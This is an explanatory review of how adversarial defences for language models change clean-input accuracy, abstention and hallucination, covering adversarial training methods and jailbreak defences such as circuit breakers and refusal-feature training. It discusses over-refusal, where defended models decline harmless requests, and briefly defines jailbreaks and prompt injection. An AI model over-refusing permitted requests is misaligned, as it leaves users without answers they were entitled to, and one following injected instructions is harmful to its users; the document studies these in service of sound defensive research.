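# How adversarial robustness methods affect clean-input accuracy and hallucination in language models

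## What are robustness, clean accuracy, hallucination and abstention?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can use this ability to continue a text, answer a question or label a sentence. Adversarial robustness is how well the model works when someone has written or altered its input to make it fail. Researchers have built many defences to improve robustness. Some change how the model is trained, some change its internal representations (the lists of numbers it turns text into), and some add a check that can block an answer before the user sees it.

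A defence may also make the model better or worse at handling clean inputs, meaning those that nobody has tampered with. Some researchers report that it makes the model state fewer falsehoods too.

### Two kinds of adversarial input

The older line of research deals with classifiers, models that read a text and choose a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences for text, describes an attack on a classifier as an edit that keeps the meaning of the text but makes the model misclassify it. The attacker changes an input x into x̃ while keeping a measure of their difference, G(x, x̃), at or below a small limit ε. The edit may change single characters, words or whole sentences. For example, replacing "happy" with "glad" in a review would not change the label a human reader gives it, but may change the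 label a fragile classifier gives it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after an attacker edits the inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a wrong label. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Without any defence, the model had a clean accuracy of 51.8% and an accuracy under attack of 24.5%. Results under attack are hard to interpret without clean accuracy, because a model that gets few clean inputs right has few correct answers to lose. Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama 3 8B out of their own benchmark because these had done poorly on clean text.

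The other kind of adversarial input targets chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model has to process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. Abouzaid and colleagues treat these attacks as a fundamentally different threat from the edits described above, noting that the attacks exploit instruction-following while the edits exploit wording.

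This difference affects scoring. A review has a correct label whether or not somebody has edited it, so a good defence against edits keeps the model answering correctly. A defence against jailbreaks is usually judged successful if the model refuses. In their results tables, Abouzaid and colleagues therefore mark a high refusal rate as good on attacked inputs and a low one as good on clean inputs. A defence that made the model more likely to refuse all inputs would score very well on attacked inputs, and the problem would show up only in the results for clean inputs.

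### Hallucination, and what researchers measure in its place

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July (or 7 March, since it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January.

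Broadly defined, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as an answer. A spelling mistake is not a hallucination, because it deceives nobody. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt (DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK"), from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly separates factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge that anyone can check, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied context or instructions.

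The last five words of that definition matter because a model that replies "probably June, but I have no real basis for that" does not mislead anyone in the way that a bare "15 June" does. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of checking only whether the answer is correct, because it gives both replies the same mark.

Kalai and colleagues also have a theory of where these falsehoods come from. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it learned them from its training text. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model fresh from its first stage of training should hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least about equal to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to give false dates for at least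 20% of all the birthdays. A defence that adds no new facts cannot fill these gaps, so the model can reliably avoid a falsehood about a missing fact only by declining to answer.

Researchers rarely measure hallucination by checking free text claim by claim. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses only multiple-choice benchmarks because free text needs an automated grader, often another language model, which can introduce errors. Work on defences uses similar formats. For much of their evidence on hallucination, Abouzaid and colleagues report accuracy on FEVER, where the model judges claims, and on two multiple-choice datasets about common sense and social situations.

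A wrong label on such a task is only a rough stand-in for a false statement, partly because picking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it scored 39%, where guessing scores 25%. The correct options evidently differ from the wrong ones in ways a model can learn. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does see the question doesn't necessarily rely on such shortcuts.

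In a second, more direct experiment, they gave one model hard mathematics problems, once with options and once without, and compared its multiple-choice marks with whether its free answers were actually correct. Agreement between the two was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the mismatches, the model was marked right on the multiple-choice version but its free answer was wrong. When a second model instead marked the free answers by comparing them with a reference answer, agreement with true correctness rose to 0.97.

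Wrong labels and choices also differ from hallucinations in content. Labelling a false claim as true comes close to endorsing a falsehood. But finding too little evidence for a true claim is only overcautious, and picking the second-best reaction to a social situation is poor judgement; neither involves making anything up. Free text, on the other hand, can include inventions that no list of options contains, such as a court case that never took place. But free-text scores can also be misleading, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, exact-match grading marks a correct answer wrong if the reference list lacks that wording.

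Label accuracy still matters, because a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones has little chance of producing only true ones. Kalai and colleagues quantify this link for models after their first stage of training. If one uses the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from invalid ones, its generation error rate is at least roughly twice the sorting error rate. Better sorting lowers this minimum, but the model may still generate errors at a rate well above it.

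### Right, wrong and declined

Many tests allow a third outcome besides right and wrong. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as the most correct answers with the fewest incorrect ones.

The 2025 survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) lists three reasons for a model to decline to answer: the question has no determinable answer, the model is not confident enough in its answer, or answering would violate human values such as safety and privacy. The survey calls all three abstention. A narrower usage is more helpful for questions about hallucination, in which abstention means declining because the answer is uncertain or unknown, and refusal means declining for any reason. For example, "I don't know when he was born" is an abstention, while "I can't help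 with that", in reply to a request for a weapon, is a safety refusal.

The distinction between abstention and refusal matters because only abstention is closely related to truth. Abstaining on a question that the model would have got wrong prevents a false statement. But if a model refuses a harmless question about killing a frozen computer process because it mistakes the question for a violent one, the user loses an answer that was probably fine. This is over-refusal, and so is saying "I don't know" to a question that the model could have answered correctly. Simple scoring counts all three cases the same way.

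The score sheet works as follows. Let c be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, e the share it answers wrongly and a the share it declines, so that c + e + a = 1. The share of questions it answers at all, the coverage, is

coverage = c + e = 1 − a.

Out of N questions the model answers N(c + e) and gets Nc of them right. Dividing the second number by the first gives the accuracy on answered questions alone, which Wen and colleagues list as "reliable accuracy":

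answered-only accuracy = c / (c + e).

Clean accuracy over all clean inputs is c. Rearranging the two formulas gives c = coverage × answered-only accuracy, so answered-only accuracy can rise while the number of correct answers falls, if coverage falls fast enough.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it instead declines 30 of them, 25 that it would have got wrong and 5 that it would have got right, it has 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 78.6% (55 out of 70). The last row of the table shows a different model that declines nothing and is actually better at answering the questions.

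| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Original, declining 30 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 78.6% |
| Better answers, none declined | 79 | 21 | 0 | 100% | 79% |

By answered-only accuracy the last two models are practically the same. One of them gives 24 more correct answers than the other.

A model can raise its answered-only accuracy by declining questions if it is even slightly better than chance at picking out the ones it would get wrong. Suppose it gets a share p of the questions right when it answers them all. If it instead declines a share d of them, and would have got a share q of those right, its answered-only accuracy becomes (p − qd) / (1 − d), which is higher than p exactly when q is lower than p. In the example, q is 5 out of 30, about 17%, and p is 60%. If the model declined at random,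 q would equal p on average, and declining would not raise accuracy on average.

The trade may still be worthwhile, because wrong answers fell from 40 to 15, which helps anyone who would have acted on them. The declining model even makes fewer errors than the model in the last row, which gets 21 wrong. A model can therefore hallucinate less without getting any better at answering, so the two improvements need separate evidence.

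Real systems show the same pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had several models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the first was kept; otherwise, it was replaced with "I don't know". This procedure can withhold answers but cannot correct them. For GPT-5, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%. The reported scores with a one-point penalty for each error imply that the share answered incorrectly fell from about 44% to about 14%. Accuracy on the questions it answered would then have risen from roughly 53% to 75%.

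Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. In the same 2026 work, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Counting only answered questions, GPT-5-mini looks twice as accurate, at about 43% against 21%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess if unsure, the models almost stopped abstaining, and GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was therefore only slightly better at answering, but much better at abstaining when its answer would have been wrong.

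A defence against adversarial inputs can make a model answer more accurately, answer less often, or both. Abouzaid and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 43 percentage points on clean inputs for a combined defence that can refuse inputs, but they compute accuracy only on the inputs it did not refuse. They suggest that clean performance improves because one component contributes useful features of the text and another learns when to abstain. The useful features would produce more correct answers to the same questions, while abstention could raise the score without any new correct answers. A higher score on clean inputs is therefore not enough to show that the model answers more accurately.

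## Does adversarial training change accuracy on ordinary text?

Adversarial training usually changes accuracy on ordinary text, and the direction depends on what the training perturbs. In most experiments since 2019, training with small perturbations to a classifier's internal representations of words raised its clean accuracy, often by about one percentage point. Training on texts with substituted words has sometimes raised clean accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Training that aims to guarantee a correct answer under every allowed substitution lowered it by four to eight percentage points.

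In almost all of these experiments, the model had to label every input, so coverage was 100% and the model could not have gained accuracy by declining hard inputs.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this goal as

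min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an input, y its correct label, δ a perturbation, ε the limit on its size, L the loss and E the average over examples.

The inner step, the "max", simulates the attacker, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the input, then moves δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now larger than ε, PGD pulls it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeating this several times gives a perturbation close to the worst one.

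The outer step, the "min", is ordinary training on the perturbed input. It keeps δ fixed and changes θ to reduce the loss on x + δ. Both steps then repeat on the next batch, because a perturbation that raised the loss under the old parameters may not raise it under the new ones.

This objective includes clean inputs indirectly. The attacker can always choose δ = 0, so the worst-case loss on an example is never lower than the clean loss, and a model with a very low worst-case loss would also do well on clean inputs. But when no model can achieve a low worst-case loss on every example, the parameters that minimise that loss may differ from those that give the best clean accuracy.

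### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is correct 95% of the time, so ordinary training will favour the weak features.

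Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives their average the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The change is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is more than four points lower than that of a classifier that averages the weak features. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training produces the robust classifier and ordinary training produces the fragile one.

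They also prove that any classifier on this problem that gets a share s of clean inputs wrong has an accuracy of at most s × p / (1 − p) under the attack. When p is 95%, this limit is 19s, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% can get at most 76%.

This happens because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class. For example, if an input with label +1 has a correct strong feature, the attack makes its weak features point to −1. It then looks the same as a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, even with more training data, so it can get the attacked one right only by getting the clean one wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of their class, and the corresponding attacked inputs make up 95% of theirs, which gives the factor of 19.

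The argument applies when no available feature is both hard to manipulate and nearly perfect at predicting the label, the attacker can shift all the weak features together, and the correct label stays the same. The learner must also have enough data to find and use the weak features. In image experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. Their explanation is that worst-case perturbations serve as extra training examples, which are most useful when real ones are few.

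Adversarial training on full datasets can greatly reduce image models' accuracy on clean inputs. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. They also note that earlier researchers had seen clean accuracy rise in language models.

### Do the assumptions hold for text?

Some adversarial training methods change accuracy on ordinary text. A long film review contains many words that each give slight evidence of the writer's opinion, and an attacker can change many of them at once, all in the same direction. For example, changing "best" to "better" leaves a review positive but weakens one clue. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the ways to reword reviews from IMDB, a film website, by replacing words with similar ones, and found that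 the median review had 10³¹ versions.

Accuracy on text may not have to depend on brittle features. People can still judge a review after it has been reworded, so useful information evidently survives the rewording. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a classifier both robust and accurate may exist for real datasets, but they argue that current models may rely on brittle features anyway, in which case robust training removes something the models were using.

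The amount of data also differs. Researchers usually take a model already trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a labelled dataset for one task. These datasets can be small. For example, MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, has about 3,700 training pairs. Adversarial training helped on images in a similar situation, when the training set was small.

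An attacker can make an image very slightly brighter but can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Researchers therefore either search for harmful word substitutions or perturb the embeddings, which are the model's internal representations of words. Embeddings can change by any amount, so researchers can use projected gradient descent (PGD) on them, but a perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to an actual word.

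### FreeLB and ALUM: perturbing the embeddings

FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, perturbs embeddings during fine-tuning. For each batch of examples it works as follows:

1. Convert the text into embeddings, X, and add a small random perturbation, δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ and compute the loss. A single backward pass then gives two gradients, one for changing the parameters to lower the loss and one for changing δ to raise it.
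3. Save the parameter gradient without using it yet. Move δ one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K passes. Average the K saved gradients and update the parameters once.

Standard PGD training runs similar passes but trains only on the final perturbation. The parameter gradients from the earlier passes take almost no extra computation, which is why FreeLB has "free" in its name. "LB" stands for "large batch", because each update averages over K perturbed copies of every example.

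The handling of dropout noticeably affects the results. Models such as RoBERTa use dropout to switch off a random selection of units during training. If the selection changes between passes, each step raises the loss of a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the selection fixed within a batch. On RTE, a small dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs was 85.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1 with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.1 with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

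FreeLB raised the overall GLUE test score of BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that researchers widely use as a classifier, from 78.3 to 79.4. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks, and the gain was uneven across them. BERT-base improved from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, but its accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8 to 83.5. The size of some gains also depends on the baseline. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB improved RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT trained on much more text, from 77.6 to 78.8. Other researchers had already reported 78.4 for the same model without FreeLB.

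Scarce training data cannot fully explain the accuracy gains. It fits the gain on RTE, which is a small dataset, but MRPC is also small and lost accuracy, and MNLI, another entailment task, gained more than a point despite having 393,000 training examples.

Zhu and colleagues instead link the gains to invariance, meaning that the model's loss changes less when its embeddings change slightly. They measured the largest rise in loss near each example, and FreeLB gave the smallest rise on all three datasets they checked. It also gave the best accuracy on two of them, but greater invariance evidently does not guarantee better answers. On MRPC, FreeLB cut the typical worst-case rise by almost two thirds, yet the model scored 91.2, against 91.7 for the ordinary one.

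ALUM, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moves adversarial training to an earlier stage, when the model learns from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + α × max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second penalises the model if a perturbation moves its output away from its own output on the clean text, whether or not that output was correct. Liu and colleagues prefer this to using the correct label in both terms because the "correct" hidden word is often only one of several that would fit.

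Adversarial steps take longer than ordinary ones, so a model trained with ALUM might improve just because it got more computation. To control for this, the experiment compared three BERT models: one trained for a million ordinary steps, one for 1.6 million ordinary steps, and one for a million steps of which the last 500,000 used ALUM. The second and third took about the same time to train.

| Test | BERT, 1M steps | BERT, 1.6M steps | ALUM |
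|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, matched set (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

Extra computation accounts for nearly half the gain on SQuAD 1.1 and about a third on the other two. The rest appears to come from ALUM. With RoBERTa-large, another 100,000 ordinary training steps barely changed MNLI accuracy (90.2 to 90.3), while ALUM raised it to 90.9.

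SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, on which the model should abstain. It is the only test here where better abstention could raise the score, and ALUM gained most on it. The overall F1 score does not separate better abstention from better answers. MNLI and SQuAD 1.1 do not allow abstention, so the gains there must come from better answers.

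### Training on substituted words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which alters the text itself and was designed to use less computation than earlier word-substitution attacks. A2T ranks the words in a text by how strongly the loss responds to changes in their embeddings. It then replaces them in that order, one at a time, with near-synonyms drawn from word vectors built to keep antonyms apart. It rejects a replacement that changes the part of speech or, as judged by a smaller language model, changes the sentence's meaning too much. The classifier trains on both the original and altered texts, and the altered texts keep their original labels.

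Yoo and Qi fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three runs each. A2T raised clean accuracy in six of the eight model-dataset pairs, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Some of these gains are tiny. On a film-review dataset with about 1,000 test examples, BERT's gain amounts to about two more reviews classified correctly. Both losses were on SNLI, an entailment dataset with 550,000 training examples, many times more than any of the others. This fits the pattern that Tsipras and colleagues found with images, although SNLI also involves a different task from the other three datasets, where the model classifies whether a review is positive.

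A variant, A2T-MLM, takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. It lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 3 points. A masked language model suggests words that fit the sentence, but some of them reverse its meaning. For example, it might replace "good" with "bad" in "the acting was good". If the altered review keeps its positive label, the classifier learns from a wrong label. The two versions of A2T otherwise use the same procedure, so this comparison is strong evidence that the choice of substitutes can determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

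### Certified training

Ordinary adversarial training covers only the perturbations that its search finds. Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee for all 10³¹ versions of a review, too many to check individually, so they used interval bound propagation. For each word, they take the embeddings of all its allowed substitutes and record the lowest and highest value in each dimension. They then calculate the range of values that could result at each layer of the network, given the range at the layer before. This gives them an upper limit on the loss for any combination of substitutes. If the answer would be correct even at this limit, it is certified.

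Training minimises a weighted sum of the clean loss and this upper limit. On IMDB reviews, the best model's accuracy under attack rose from about 8% to 75%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a simpler model's accuracy under attack rose from 40.5% to 75%, while its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

The IMDB model got only 86% of clean *training* examples right, a lower accuracy than the ordinary model had on new examples, so overfitting does not explain the drop. Making the network wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. The bounds are loose because a box around the vectors for a few words also contains points that correspond to none of those words, so the model has to withstand changes that no attacker could make in text.

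Protecting a model against word substitutions may also remove useful distinctions between words. Jia and colleagues considered a crude defence that gives neighbouring words the same embedding, then does the same for their neighbours, and so on. More than 19,000 of 50,000 words would end up with a single embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Certified training is much less extreme, but it still requires the model to give the same answer when words are replaced by their neighbours, and some differences in strength between similar words help to classify ordinary reviews.

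### Why the direction depends on the method

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared several approaches directly in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, using BERT to classify film reviews. Two of their methods perturb embeddings. PGD-AT adds the resulting loss to the clean loss, and LDS adds a penalty for changed outputs, much like ALUM's. The table shows their IMDB results beside the earlier ones.

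| Experiment | Method | Clean accuracy without it | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Certified training | 89 | 81 | −8 |
| Yoo and Qi | A2T | 93.97 | 94.49 | +0.52 |
| Yoo and Qi | A2T-MLM | 93.97 | 93.05 | −0.92 |
| Altinisik and colleagues | A2T | 93.49 | 92.59 | −0.90 |
| Altinisik and colleagues | A2T-MLM | 93.49 | 92.70 | −0.79 |
| Altinisik and colleagues | LDS | 93.49 | 93.24 | −0.25 |
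| Altinisik and colleagues | PGD-AT | 93.49 | 93.80 | +0.31 |

Both laboratories used a BERT model and the same dataset, but A2T raised accuracy in one and lowered it in the other. An effect this small can evidently change sign with the details of training, so a half-point difference in a single study is weak evidence. PGD-AT was more consistent. It also improved accuracy on the other set of film reviews, from 85.3% to 86.6%, and on Yelp reviews, which the models had not trained on.

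Certified training is harder to compare with the other methods because Jia and colleagues used small networks with designs that predate BERT. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares existing defences with a new one, PuRe, on a single model, BERT-base. The existing defences include DNE, which trains on random mixtures of the embeddings of each word and its synonyms.

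| Clean accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK (entailment) | 86.93 | 88.79 | 82.13 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 84.40 | 85.45 | 73.04 |

The gap between FreeLB and DNE on MRPC is over 12 points, so the choice of defence matters far more here than the mere fact of having one. FreeLB makes small changes around each word's own embedding, so the label almost certainly remains correct. DNE moves much further, to anywhere between a word and its synonyms. That probably does the most harm in a task like MRPC, where the answer can depend on whether two similar words mean quite the same thing. (FreeLB's gain on MRPC is itself the reverse of the small loss that Zhu and colleagues reported for BERT-base.)

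The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy seems to depend more on how large the perturbations are, and whether the original label still applies to the perturbed input, than on whether the objective includes a clean-loss term. Certified training includes one and still loses accuracy, while FreeLB trains only on perturbed embeddings and usually gains accuracy.

The accuracy gains from training on embedding perturbations are limited evidence about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because embeddings can change in ways that words cannot. But they limit the size of the perturbation, which keeps it close to the original word's embedding, and the embedding of a real substitute may be well outside that limit. In tests by Altinisik and colleagues, PGD-AT gave little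 protection against word substitution. Averaged over four attacks on IMDB reviews, the success rate was 66% against PGD-AT and 64% against ordinary BERT. PGD-AT became more accurate without becoming much more robust to edited text, so it does not refute the argument that robustness reduces accuracy.

In Yoo and Qi's experiments on IMDB, adversarial training with A2T cut the success rate of A2T's own attack on BERT from 43% to 13%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Altinisik and colleagues got a similar result without searching for adversarial examples. They translated the training reviews into another language and back, then trained on the paraphrases as well as the originals. The average attack success rate on IMDB fell from 64% to 42%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93.4%. Some robustness on text therefore seems possible with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The large losses appear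 when models are trained to withstand a very wide range of changes.

### Do more specialised neurons explain the gains?

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to neurons that specialise more narrowly in particular linguistic roles. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, with and without embedding perturbations. For each part of speech, they found the most relevant neurons and listed the words that activated each one most strongly. If a neuron specialises in adjectives, most words on its list should be adjectives.

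For adjectives, 6 of 10 words matched under PGD-AT, compared with 2 of 15 under ordinary training. Across all eight reported categories, 48 of 73 words matched for PGD-AT and 33 of 71 for ordinary BERT. This suggests more specialisation under PGD-AT, but the numbers are small and some categories showed the opposite pattern. For past-tense verbs, all five words matched under ordinary training and none did under PGD-AT.

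A second test fits their explanation less well. They trained a simple linear model to do the task using only the ten highest-ranked neurons. If specialised neurons caused the better accuracy, PGD-AT should have scored highest, since it was the most accurate on film reviews. It scored 35.3%, barely above ordinary BERT's 34.2%. LDS scored 38.6%, even though it had lost accuracy on IMDB and had fallen from 87% to 82% on Yelp after training on the smaller set of film reviews.

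The study also doesn't establish that the specialised neurons caused the accuracy gains. The networks with these neurons labelled parts of speech, while the gains were in classifying film reviews. The study didn't test whether altering the specialised neurons in a review classifier would remove the gain. The neurons may be a side effect of the training, or have nothing to do with the gain.

Liu and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for why text differs from images. Perturbed embeddings may tend to stay among the representations that real text could produce ("on the manifold"). Training on such realistic variations helps a model handle new examples. The researchers leave the theoretical analysis to future work.

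### Would random noise do as well?

None of these explanations requires the perturbations to be adversarial. Perhaps any small disturbance of the embeddings would stop a model from relying on irrelevant details of its training examples. Random noise also takes much less compute, because it needs no search for the worst perturbation. NEFTune, a 2023 method for fine-tuning chat models, adds only random noise to the embeddings.

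FreeLB itself includes some random noise, because its first pass uses the random starting perturbation, before any step has raised the loss. With three passes, a third of every parameter update comes from this noise. Zhu and colleagues compare FreeLB with other adversarial methods in their main experiments, and Liu and colleagues control for training time, but neither comparison separates the effect of noise from that of the adversarial search. Separating them would require running FreeLB with a fresh random perturbation at every pass and keeping the number of passes, the dropout and the size of the perturbations unchanged.

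Even with this control, a fair comparison would try several noise sizes, because random noise is a much weaker disturbance than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. A text of 100 tokens in BERT-base has 76,800 numbers in its embeddings. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that raises the loss fastest. Typically only about 1/√76,800 of the noise's length, or 0.4%, lies along that direction, and half the time it points the wrong way. Larger noise might therefore match FreeLB even if equal-sized noise did not.

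The closest available evidence is indirect. Yoo and Qi compared A2T with back-translation, which paraphrases text without trying to fool the model. A2T gave higher clean accuracy in six of eight cases, though never by much more than half a point. Adversarial examples therefore had a small advantage, at least when the training altered words. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a competition system for separating the logic of an argument from its content, reports a tie instead. A version trained with FreeLB got a ranking score of 57.53, as did a version with a penalty for inconsistent predictions that takes less compute. The two versions also differed in one other training term, so the tie is only suggestive.

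### From BERT to larger models

The BERT and RoBERTa models in these experiments have at most a few hundred million parameters, and the results show no clear trend with size. FreeLB raised the GLUE score by 1.1 points for BERT-base but only 0.3 for RoBERTa-large, for which Zhu and colleagues submitted an ensemble of seven models per task, possibly because a better-trained model has less to gain. But on MNLI, ALUM raised the larger RoBERTa's score by 0.7 points and the smaller one's by 0.5.

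Recent work has often stayed with models of this size. The 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, for example, used BERT-base, which was released in 2018. One reason is the extra computation that adversarial training requires. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model because each update requires several passes through the network. But Abouzaid and colleagues included FreeLB in their 2026 tests on Llama 3 8B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large.

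## Do defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection change ordinary answers?

Defences for chat models usually lower scores on knowledge tests by less than three percentage points, at least in evaluations by researchers who develop such defences. Their effect on usefulness varies more, and knowledge tests can fail to detect it. Some defended models refuse harmless requests more often, and some mishandle a user's instructions because the instructions resemble an attacker's.

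Unlike the classifiers in the earlier experiments, a chat model can decline to answer, so a defence can reduce the share of questions the model answers as well as the accuracy of its answers.

### How the defences work

A defence has to change how a model responds to attacks without changing how it responds to everything else. Training therefore pushes the model away from unwanted responses while preserving its ordinary behaviour, either by penalising changes to that behaviour or by including examples of ordinary conversation.

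Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compare the model's internal representations during training with those of a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where h is the representation in the changing model and h₀ the one in the frozen copy. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising it turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction. A model that starts to write something harmful then tends to break off into a refusal or meaningless text.

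For ordinary text, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which penalises any change from h₀. During training, weight shifts from the first loss to this one until the two count equally. The ordinary text comes from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues also added examples of proper refusals. Leaving these out cut the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6% but also reduced the model's capabilities.

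*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a method closer to FreeLB, but it perturbs representations at four deeper layers instead of the word embeddings. The perturbations make a harmful response more likely and a refusal less likely. The model learns to refuse despite them, because one term in its loss raises the probability of the refusal and another lowers the probability of the harmful response.

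Sheshadri and colleagues alternated this training with normal fine-tuning on UltraChat to preserve Llama 2's ordinary behaviour. For Llama 3, they instead penalised the KL divergence, which measures how far the defended model's next-word probabilities are from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better, possibly because it keeps the model close to its original answers, whereas fine-tuning teaches it UltraChat's.

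Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, avoid the search for a harmful perturbation. They average the model's representations of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, the refusal feature, is a direction the model uses to recognise harmful requests. Successful jailbreaks tend to weaken it, so that a harmful request looks harmless to the model. The training removes the feature from harmful requests with probability p and teaches the model to refuse anyway:

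loss = −p log P(refusal | h − r) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h) − log P(helpful answer | h′).

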